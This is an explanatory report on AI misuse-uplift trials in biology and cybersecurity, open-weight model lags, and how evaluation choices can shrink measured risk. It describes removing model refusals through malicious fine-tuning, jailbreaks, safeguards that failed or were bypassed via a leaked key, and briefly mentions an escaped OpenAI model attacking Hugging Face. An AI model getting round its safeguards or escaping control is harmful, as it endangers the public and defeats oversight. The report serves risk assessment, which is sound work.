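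*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems to be solved on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science or engineering background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who could program, worked either with models or without them throughout. Participants working with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

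Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The abstract describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. The 95% confidence interval, the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

Access to models helped on seven of the eight sets of problems. The exception was a long virology exercise for which Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. The groups scored about the same, 0.58 without models and 0.53 with them. The researchers suspect that models mainly help people find the right paper, and that handing it out removed this advantage. This explanation is plausible, but refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions also affected the exercise.

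Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues describe, was much larger. In it, 527 people with limited training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts marked the plans without knowing who had used a model. Participants were in one of three groups:

- The first group wrote a plan with only the internet and revised it on a second day with an unreleased Amazon model.
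- The second wrote a plan with only the internet.
- The third wrote a plan with the model from the start.

Amazon's trial measured help with writing a new plan separately from help with improving an existing one. Amazon counted uplift as material only if at least one measure of quality improved in both comparisons by at least 10% of the scale, and the improvement was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Only the radiological plans met these criteria. Amazon then added safety training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when retested.

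The rule is demanding, since a model that greatly improved new plans but did little for existing ones would fail it. The second-day comparison, however, is biased toward finding an effect, because nobody revised a plan without the model and some of the improvement may have come from four more hours of work. A fourth group that spent the second day with only the internet would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

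### In the laboratory

A written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested practical skill by giving ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. None of the employees had done such work before. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet alone. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about one time in four.

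The task was also too easy to measure uplift well. If most people in the comparison group succeed, a model can't raise the success rate much. Experts made this worse by advising participants who were stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI.

The next large trial had the opposite problem. Between June and August 2025, the research organization Active Site gave 153 novices free use of a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Participants were set five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned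 off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants any laboratory techniques.

The main measure, which Active Site registered in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks. One of these was cell culture, or keeping cells alive and growing.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
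| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

On the main measure, four people succeeded with models and five without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with effects ranging from cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

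Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

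Active Site wrote in its own commentary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the main result gave it "some confidence there was not a large effect." This conclusion is reasonable if "large" means a tripling of the success rate.

The trials by Zhang and colleagues and Active Site used many of the same models, but only one found a clear effect. This may be partly because much laboratory skill is physical. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often made mistakes when a task required analysing DNA sequences, and a novice can't easily recognize such errors.

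### In cybersecurity

Participants in cybersecurity trials can attempt a whole attack because a simulated network makes it safe. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND divided 157 people of various skill levels about equally between groups with and without AI. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

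AI's effects on completing a whole attack were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Novices gained most at the start of an attack, which suggests that the models helped them more with getting started than with later stages. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues therefore measured the models with some of their safeguards working, whereas Active Site had turned the classifiers off.

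*Beyond Automation* (2026) studied 40 people doing penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses in a system with its owner's permission. Access to language models increased the number of valid findings and the range of systems they came from, but the highest individual score came from someone working without a model. A model can therefore raise the average without raising the best performance. Which matters more depends on whether the feared attacker is one expert or many amateurs.

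### A trial against an open-weight rival

In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the comparison group used another open-weight model, Kimi K3, instead of a search engine. Ten people with no scientific or technical education used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, relying only on their assigned model.

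The Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 points and the Beam users averaged 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI saw slight evidence that Beam was safer and concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift.

The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over the web. It can still set an upper limit on that uplift, because nobody can gain more points from a model than they score with it. But the limit applies only to people with this little training and time, and ten users are too few to reliably detect rare successes. If one in ten Beam users could match that score of 56, a group of ten would still include no such person 35% of the time.

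Refusals may also explain some of the gap. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Reflection AI's account of the trial doesn't mention removing the refusals. People who download Beam can train them away, so the relevant comparison for an open-weight release is between the two models with their refusals removed.

Reflection AI cited the trial and the wide availability of comparable capability among its reasons for rating Beam's biological risk as "Limited". These two arguments don't fit together well. If neither model helps novices, Beam adds little risk because both models lack the capability, so the availability argument doesn't apply. To argue that a model adds little risk because the capability is already available, a developer has to show both that the existing model gives substantial uplift over the web and that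 its own model adds little more, which a trial with only two groups can't do.

### What a null result can rule out

Active Site had planned its trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Only 6.6% of the internet-only group did. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the eight-week trial of 153 people had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

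In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety trials should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni's, can hide real risks, and ask researchers to publish the uncorrected results too.

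By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. This is sensible for a researcher claiming that a model helps people, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss, which is convenient for a developer hoping to find none. Keeping the same statistical power would take about 70% more participants.

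Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift trials should aim for statistical power, because people vary so much, and prefer to observe in detail where participants get stuck. Such observation can show how a model helps, but it can't support a claim that the help is too small to matter. A developer needs to support that claim if it argues that its model adds little risk because the capability is already available.

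An *equivalence test* can support that claim. Researchers state in advance the largest uplift they would consider harmless, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. Active Site's interval ended at 2.62, so its trial would have passed if the limit had been a tripling of the success rate and failed if it had been a doubling. Choosing the limit requires a judgement about harm, which can't be derived from statistics. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect of concern, but Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.53 as a reason for stronger safeguards. A trial designed to detect only fivefold effects could easily have missed it.

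A null result also applies only to the models in the trial. GPT-5 came out during Active Site's trial, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, the tested models were at least six months old. A positive result for an open-weight model stays relevant longer, because people keep the copies they have downloaded and the capability remains available.

### From volunteers to attackers

Even a perfectly run planning trial measures only what experts think of a plan. Amazon's experts often disagreed. For the biological plans written with the model, the technical experts put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while specialists in terrorism and policing put it at 25%. Nobody could check which group was right without carrying out the plans.

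Laboratory trials leave out other parts of an attack. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, so its participants never had to buy anything suspicious or avoid attention. It also forbade them to study at home or ask anyone for help. A real attacker would not be given a laboratory, but might have years to work, accomplices and a much stronger motive than participants who were paid by the hour.

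Averages are also a poor guide to attackers, because a catastrophe might need only one success and the people who attempt to cause one are not a random sample of undergraduates. The single participant who scored 56 with Kimi K3 may matter more than the eight who scored zero, but with only one such person it is impossible to tell whether the score was due to the model or the person.

### How a sponsor can shrink measured uplift

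A developer usually pays for the trial of its own model and benefits if the measured uplift is small. Several ordinary choices in running a trial reduce measured uplift, so the developer can get a small result without falsifying anything.

**The comparison group.** A sponsor can make the tested model look less helpful by giving this group a strong existing model, or by being careless about what "internet only" means. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Active Site blocked these on its network, and Zhang and colleagues told participants to use a search setting without them. Participants may also use a chatbot secretly. Four of Active Site's 76 internet-only participants admitted to some use of AI, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. In a trial with looser controls, such use would make the two groups more alike.

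A trial's time limit affects how much uplift it finds. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with models kept improving on most tasks as the hours passed, while the scores of people without them hardly changed, so a shorter trial would have found less uplift. A very long trial can also find less uplift on a task that people can eventually work out for themselves, because the comparison group has time to catch up.

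**Training.** People who don't know how to use a model get less from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives the example of participants who don't realize they can upload photographs of their experiments. Even after four hours of training, 40% of the model users in Active Site's trial never uploaded an image. Most practitioners interviewed for the standard wanted participants in safety trials to have AI training or experience. Giving both groups the same training, as Active Site did, keeps the comparison fair.

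A trial's reported result can depend on which success measure is used. A sponsor could accurately cite the first row of the Active Site table to report no benefit, and a campaigner could accurately cite the third to report a significant one. A strict pass-or-fail measure on a very hard task hides partial progress, and a rule like Amazon's, which requires several effects at once, makes a finding of uplift less likely.

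The same choices can exaggerate uplift. An organization that wanted an alarming result could give the comparison group poor tools and test only the task on which the model was strongest.

### Fixing the design in advance

*Preregistration* limits this freedom. Before the trial, researchers file a dated record of their comparison group, main measure and planned analysis, so that readers can see any later changes. Active Site preregistered its trial but lowered the standard for one task after the trial ended. It disclosed the change and made it before the analysts knew which participants had used models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes keep confidential registries and review the methods before data collection, since a public plan for a weapons trial could itself be dangerous.

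Preregistration doesn't correct a bad choice of baseline, because a sponsor can register a bad baseline as easily as a good one, but adding a third group can. If one group has only the internet, another adds the best existing model, and a third adds the new model, a single trial measures uplift against both a fixed and a moving baseline. In the example with the 100-point scale, the trial would show that the old model adds 25 points to the web and the new one adds 5 more. The developer could then argue for credit for what the old model already provides, while still reporting the total of 30. If attackers can remove the old model's refusals, the trial should use a version without them. All three groups need equal time and training.

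Cost is the main obstacle. Reliably detecting the 5-point difference takes hundreds of people, and a laboratory trial of that size would be larger than any so far. A developer that can't afford a trial that large can still publish the confidence interval from a smaller one and drop the claim that its model adds no risk.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a different extra condition, in which the model does the task alone. Zhang and colleagues included one for most tasks, and models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, the best model alone scored 0.61 and the assisted novices scored 0.42. The difference indicates how much the uplift measured among novices may understate what a skilled user could gain from the same models.

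### Predicting uplift for new models

Trials take months and developers release models every few weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using old trials to predict uplift for new models from *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions that a model answers by itself:

predicted uplift = b<sub>1</sub> × (score on benchmark 1) + b<sub>2</sub> × (score on benchmark 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the weights, b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub> and so on, from models that had gone through both a trial and the benchmarks. They could then use a new model's benchmark scores to predict its uplift within a day, and run a trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift crossed a preset level.

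The method needs many comparable trials, but so far there are few. Each trial tests only a handful of models, and the trials differ in task, participants and measure of success. Weights fitted to the computer tasks of Zhang and colleagues would predict substantial help from the models of mid-2025, while those fitted to Active Site's main measure would predict none. Every trial would also have to use the same kind of comparison group. Otherwise, predicted uplift could fall just because later trials gave that group better tools.

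Extrapolation is also a problem, because forecasts matter most for models more capable than any in the earlier trials. The same benchmark score may also translate into more uplift as people get better at working with AI.

Human forecasters have also struggled. Before Active Site's results were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model users would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to connect benchmark scores to expected harm so that companies could use a common threshold. They produced illustrative estimates for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to give an estimate.

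## Comparing a new model with models already released

Trials with volunteers take months, but a developer can run a new model and an older one through the same tests in days. If the older model does as well on a dangerous task, and attackers can already use it, the developer has grounds for claiming that the new one adds little. The four criteria for foreign availability carry over to this claim with some changes:

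| Export-control criterion | Question about the older AI model |
|---|---|
| Comparable quality | Is it as good at the dangerous task when testers put equal effort into eliciting both models' abilities? |
| Available-in-fact | Can attackers download it, or must they first trick a guarded service? |
| Sufficient quantity | Do attackers have the computing power, skill and materials to make use of it? |
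| Non-US source | Would it exist without the assessing developer's own releases and outputs? |

A claim that a capability is already available should have to meet all four criteria, as in export control. The last criterion changes most when applied to AI models. An attacker can use model weights from Beijing as well as weights from California, so the supplier's nationality matters less than whether the developer helped create the alternative it cites.

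### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI made an unusually thorough comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers made the larger model as dangerous as they could, a process they call *malicious fine-tuning*, and compared the result with models already in use.

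The researchers considered an attacker who had strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model during training for the desired behaviour, to teach gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text.

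The open-weight models in the comparison were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with them as follows:

| What the test covers | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how about making biological threats | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
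| Long answers about the stages of an attack | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Significantly better than the rivals |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so these tests did not include them.

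The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's cybersecurity performance. No model completed a simulated network attack without hints, and gpt-oss scored below o3 throughout. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 on these tests, so the results show that gpt-oss lacked the ability, but not that attackers could already get it elsewhere.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what was already available but did not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

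OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge underestimates the worst the rivals could do. That bias makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, so finding the models nearly equal anyway is fairly strong evidence that the step was small.

The troubleshooting result is harder to dismiss. Scientists with doctorates wrote the questions from protocols they had used and that could not be found online. These questions probably resemble the problems a novice would face in the lab more closely than a general quiz does. The original gpt-oss also outscored the competing models on them, so malicious fine-tuning can't fully explain the result. Export officials must compare the attributes relevant to a control's purpose, and by that standard this test deserves more than the one-quarter weight it gets in the average.

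The comparison with o3 served two purposes. First, OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so a weaker model would presumably be below it too. This argument doesn't depend on whether the capability is already available. Second, Wallace and colleagues treated a version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on the help attackers could get by tricking the public version. It is a reasonable upper limit but a poor estimate of the help a typical attacker had.

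The main outside criticism came from Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they grant that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible but object that it is "based on a moving target" and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. SecureBio's involvement partly answers the complaint about oversight, though OpenAI alone decided what the results meant.

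The comparison point shifts as new models are released, which is a problem even if every measurement is right. The week before the gpt-oss release, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) pointed out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The least cautious developer therefore sets the comparison point for everyone else. Wallace and colleagues also saw this danger, and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of small increases added up to a High or Critical level.

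### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Testers usually express the difference between open and closed models as a *lag*. They find the earliest closed model that did as well as a given open-weight one and measure the time between the two releases.

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured a longer lag for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), then tested a newer Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026). The UK's AISI released its first public analysis of the question, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses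 Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index to assess GLM-5.3.

The newest results are for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) places it on a general index, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports its results in simulated attacks on company networks.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Lag |
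|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Whole network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
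| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Whole network attacks | About 5 months |

So the lag in late 2026 is a matter of months, whoever measures it. In cybersecurity, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and in December 2026 it judged that the shorter gap it measured in July had broadly held. The table doesn't support a more precise estimate. Even for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, the lag depends on the test. Its maker's benchmark results put it level with closed models about two months older. It matched a model five months older on AISI's separate hacking tasks and one eight months older on CAISI's general tests. In AISI's simulated network attack, it fell short of a model that was seven months older and not at the frontier.

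The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither the model nor its score had changed. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, so a developer can report a shorter lag by measuring just after a rival releases one.

A lag in months also hides how far apart the abilities are. CAISI estimates abilities with a method from educational testing called *item response theory*. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and CAISI chooses the values that best fit the results, assuming that

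probability of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>δ − θ</sup>)

It then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its DeepSeek evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. Describing DeepSeek's model as "eight months behind" makes the difference sound much smaller.

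In spring 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The July lag of 4 to 7 months compares open-weight models with closed ones from before those jumps, and AISI warned that it was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat them. By November, one open model apparently had. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a June model, on three new networks with stronger defences. A developer that assumed in July that the lag would hold would have been about right, but the July figure did not justify that assumption.

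Even a correct forecast that rivals will catch up deserves only limited weight. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get today's best abilities without safeguards. A developer that publishes weights because rivals will match them in five months takes those five months away from defenders. The delay that attackers experience may also differ from the lag. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the time between two releases differs from the time people need to switch models, and that neither measures when an attack would take place.

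The evidence for biology is much weaker, and a developer that assumes the general lag of a few months also holds for pathogens is guessing. None of the lags in the table is specific to biology, and UK AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI's biology tests of GLM-5.2 measured only how readily the model answered sensitive questions. It complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, but CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct. SecureBio's 2025 tests did compare ability, but they measured the gap in points rather than months, and the models tested are now well out of date. According to UK AISI, AI models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, which makes it more important to know which open-weight models can do so.

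### Why a general comparison can miss a dangerous skill

The formula above gives each model a single ability, so it treats a model that is better at mathematics as better at everything. CAISI reduces this problem by fitting a separate scale for cybersecurity, but a model can still be good at one kind of cybersecurity task and bad at another.

Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a good example. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026. It ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena's broad text leaderboard, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

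A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

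The 32% figure overstates K3's usefulness to an attacker who needs a working exploit, because ExploitBench gives credit for intermediate steps. K3 never reached the most serious step, *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The top American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Part of the contrast with the leaderboard, however, arises because K3 was compared with different models. It had beaten Opus 4.8 on Arena, but the top American models in the joint test were much better at hacking than Opus 4.8. Earlier that month, CAISI had measured Opus 4.8 at 38% on ExploitBench, only about six points ahead of K3.

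K3's average was also misleading in the other direction, because it understated what the model could do. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the top American models reached 28.5, but one of K3's ten attempts completed all 32 steps. That one success matters most to an attacker who can easily retry. Retrying would be harder against a real company than in the simulation, where the network had no active defenders and raised no alarms.

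In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests that open-weight models may do worse on long tasks because they generalise less well (Clark, 2026). He is discussing AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 trailed by more in whole attacks than in separate tasks. AISI is more cautious, as it has tested fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters when judging whether a capability is already available, since a human partner or better software might supply the planning.

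A developer can also weaken one skill on purpose. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. The model's general scores would therefore overstate its ability to write exploits. It still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's network attack tests, perhaps because breaking into a network requires much more than writing exploits. Testing the released version also would not show how much it would cost to train the missing skill back in.

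A model can be less far behind the frontier in a dangerous skill than in general ability. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's two indexes suggest the opposite, with a longer lag in cybersecurity than overall. A developer therefore can't estimate the lag in a dangerous skill by adding a standard number of months to the general lag or subtracting one from it, and has to test that skill directly.

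### How to skew the comparison

An older model can look like an adequate substitute for a new one if the developer doesn't elicit the new model's full capabilities. Suppose a new model solves 30% of a set of dangerous tasks as released and 50% after fine-tuning, while an older one solves 35% and 40%. A developer that tests both as released will report that the older model is better, but with equal fine-tuning the new one leads by ten points.

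Even simple elicitation can affect a model's scores. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a short instruction, supplied by its maker, about how to format answers to mathematics problems, its scores rose by 5 to 10%. AISI says that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them. To check its conclusions, it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per task and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed one.

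A comparison can also rely on tests that are too easy. These are some of CAISI's scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

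The tests in the top two rows are *saturated*, meaning that nearly every strong model gets nearly everything right, so a developer can't use them to tell whether GLM-5.2 is as good as the closed models. The bottom two rows show large differences, but only the last row tests the ability to attack something. GPQA includes biology questions, but answering a multiple-choice question about cells is very different from growing a virus.

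Developers can also choose which hard tests to report. CAISI gave this as part of the reason that DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag came out as two months by one measure and eight by another. The model looked about equal to the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but not on several it left out, including PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on the questions. CAISI committed to its whole set of tests before seeing the results, which gives the same protection as preregistering a trial. CAISI needs that protection as much as DeepSeek does, since an American agency may not be neutral about how far China is behind.

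The bias depends on what the person citing the scores wants to prove. DeepSeek published flattering scores to attract customers, but a rival could quote them to argue that a dangerous ability was already available. A company that wanted tighter rules for open-weight competitors might choose the same scores, while one that wanted to dismiss the danger of open weights would choose tests on which open-weight models did badly.

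### Downloadable weights and guarded services

Capability tests of closed models often measure abilities that the public can't use. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to measure their full ability. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI did the same with Mythos 5 but ran Kimi K3.1 Pro as released. The results support the claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro makes abilities like those of Mythos 5 available, but not that Mythos 5 had already done so in June, because its customers had a version with safeguards.

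An assessor can account for safeguards by estimating what share of attackers would get past them. In the earlier example, an attacker has a 1% chance of success with a search engine, 4% with an older model and 5% with a new one. Suppose the older model is a guarded service, and only one attacker in ten can get dangerous help from it while the rest use the search engine. The average chance of success without the new model is then 1.3%, not 4%. A new open-weight model that all of them could use would add 3.7 percentage points. If the assessor treated the guarded model as freely available, the estimated increase would be only 1 percentage point.

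A *jailbreak* is a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training. Published jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed when CAISI tested them. An assessor who counted every jailbroken reply as a success would therefore overstate how much jailbreaks help attackers. The loss of detail matters less when a model's weights are open, because users can remove its refusals altogether.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes how Hugging Face defended itself against OpenAI's escaped model in July. Commercial models refused to analyse material from the live attack, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. In this case the safeguards hindered a defender, which had the skill to switch models quickly. An attacker with similar skills could presumably do the same.

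Safeguards also fail in ways that no jailbreak test would reveal. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological-weapons filters had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that disabled the filters also kept the traffic out of review. Many of the outside firms that hired the contractors could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unfiltered access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks.

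Anthropic later had another Claude model search the contractors' messages. Its staff read the most worrying conversations that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. For eleven months, anyone who could get the right job could use a guarded model without its biological filters, but apparently nobody took advantage of this.

A competitor could hardly have used this gap to argue that its own model added little risk. Competitors had no way of knowing about the gap while it was open, and it was closed by the time Anthropic disclosed it. Attackers can no longer use it, whereas they can keep using model weights they have downloaded. Such failures give a developer more reason to distrust its own safeguards than to relax them because another developer's failed.

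A promise of open weights does not make a model available either. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the model ran only on the company's own services, and the weights were due by 4 November. Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" described an intention until then. The weights were released on time, but a developer that counted the model as available in October would have been relying on a forecast. Similarly, when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, they could run only a limited set of tests, which made their estimate of its hacking ability less certain.

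### Copies, computing power and skill

Anyone can copy published weights, so what remains scarce is whatever a person needs in order to use them.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer's graphics card has. Most people who want to use the full model will therefore have to rent access to it or rent hardware to run it. Renting leaves records and gives the hosting company a chance to refuse, though some hosts will not ask what a customer is doing.

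In cybersecurity, money is not much of an obstacle. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cheapest model also got less far, so these are not the prices of a successful attack. Faisal puts the cost of a successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42. Outside the simulated networks, Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received into working attacks on six versions, for roughly $1,000 each, which criminal groups can easily afford.

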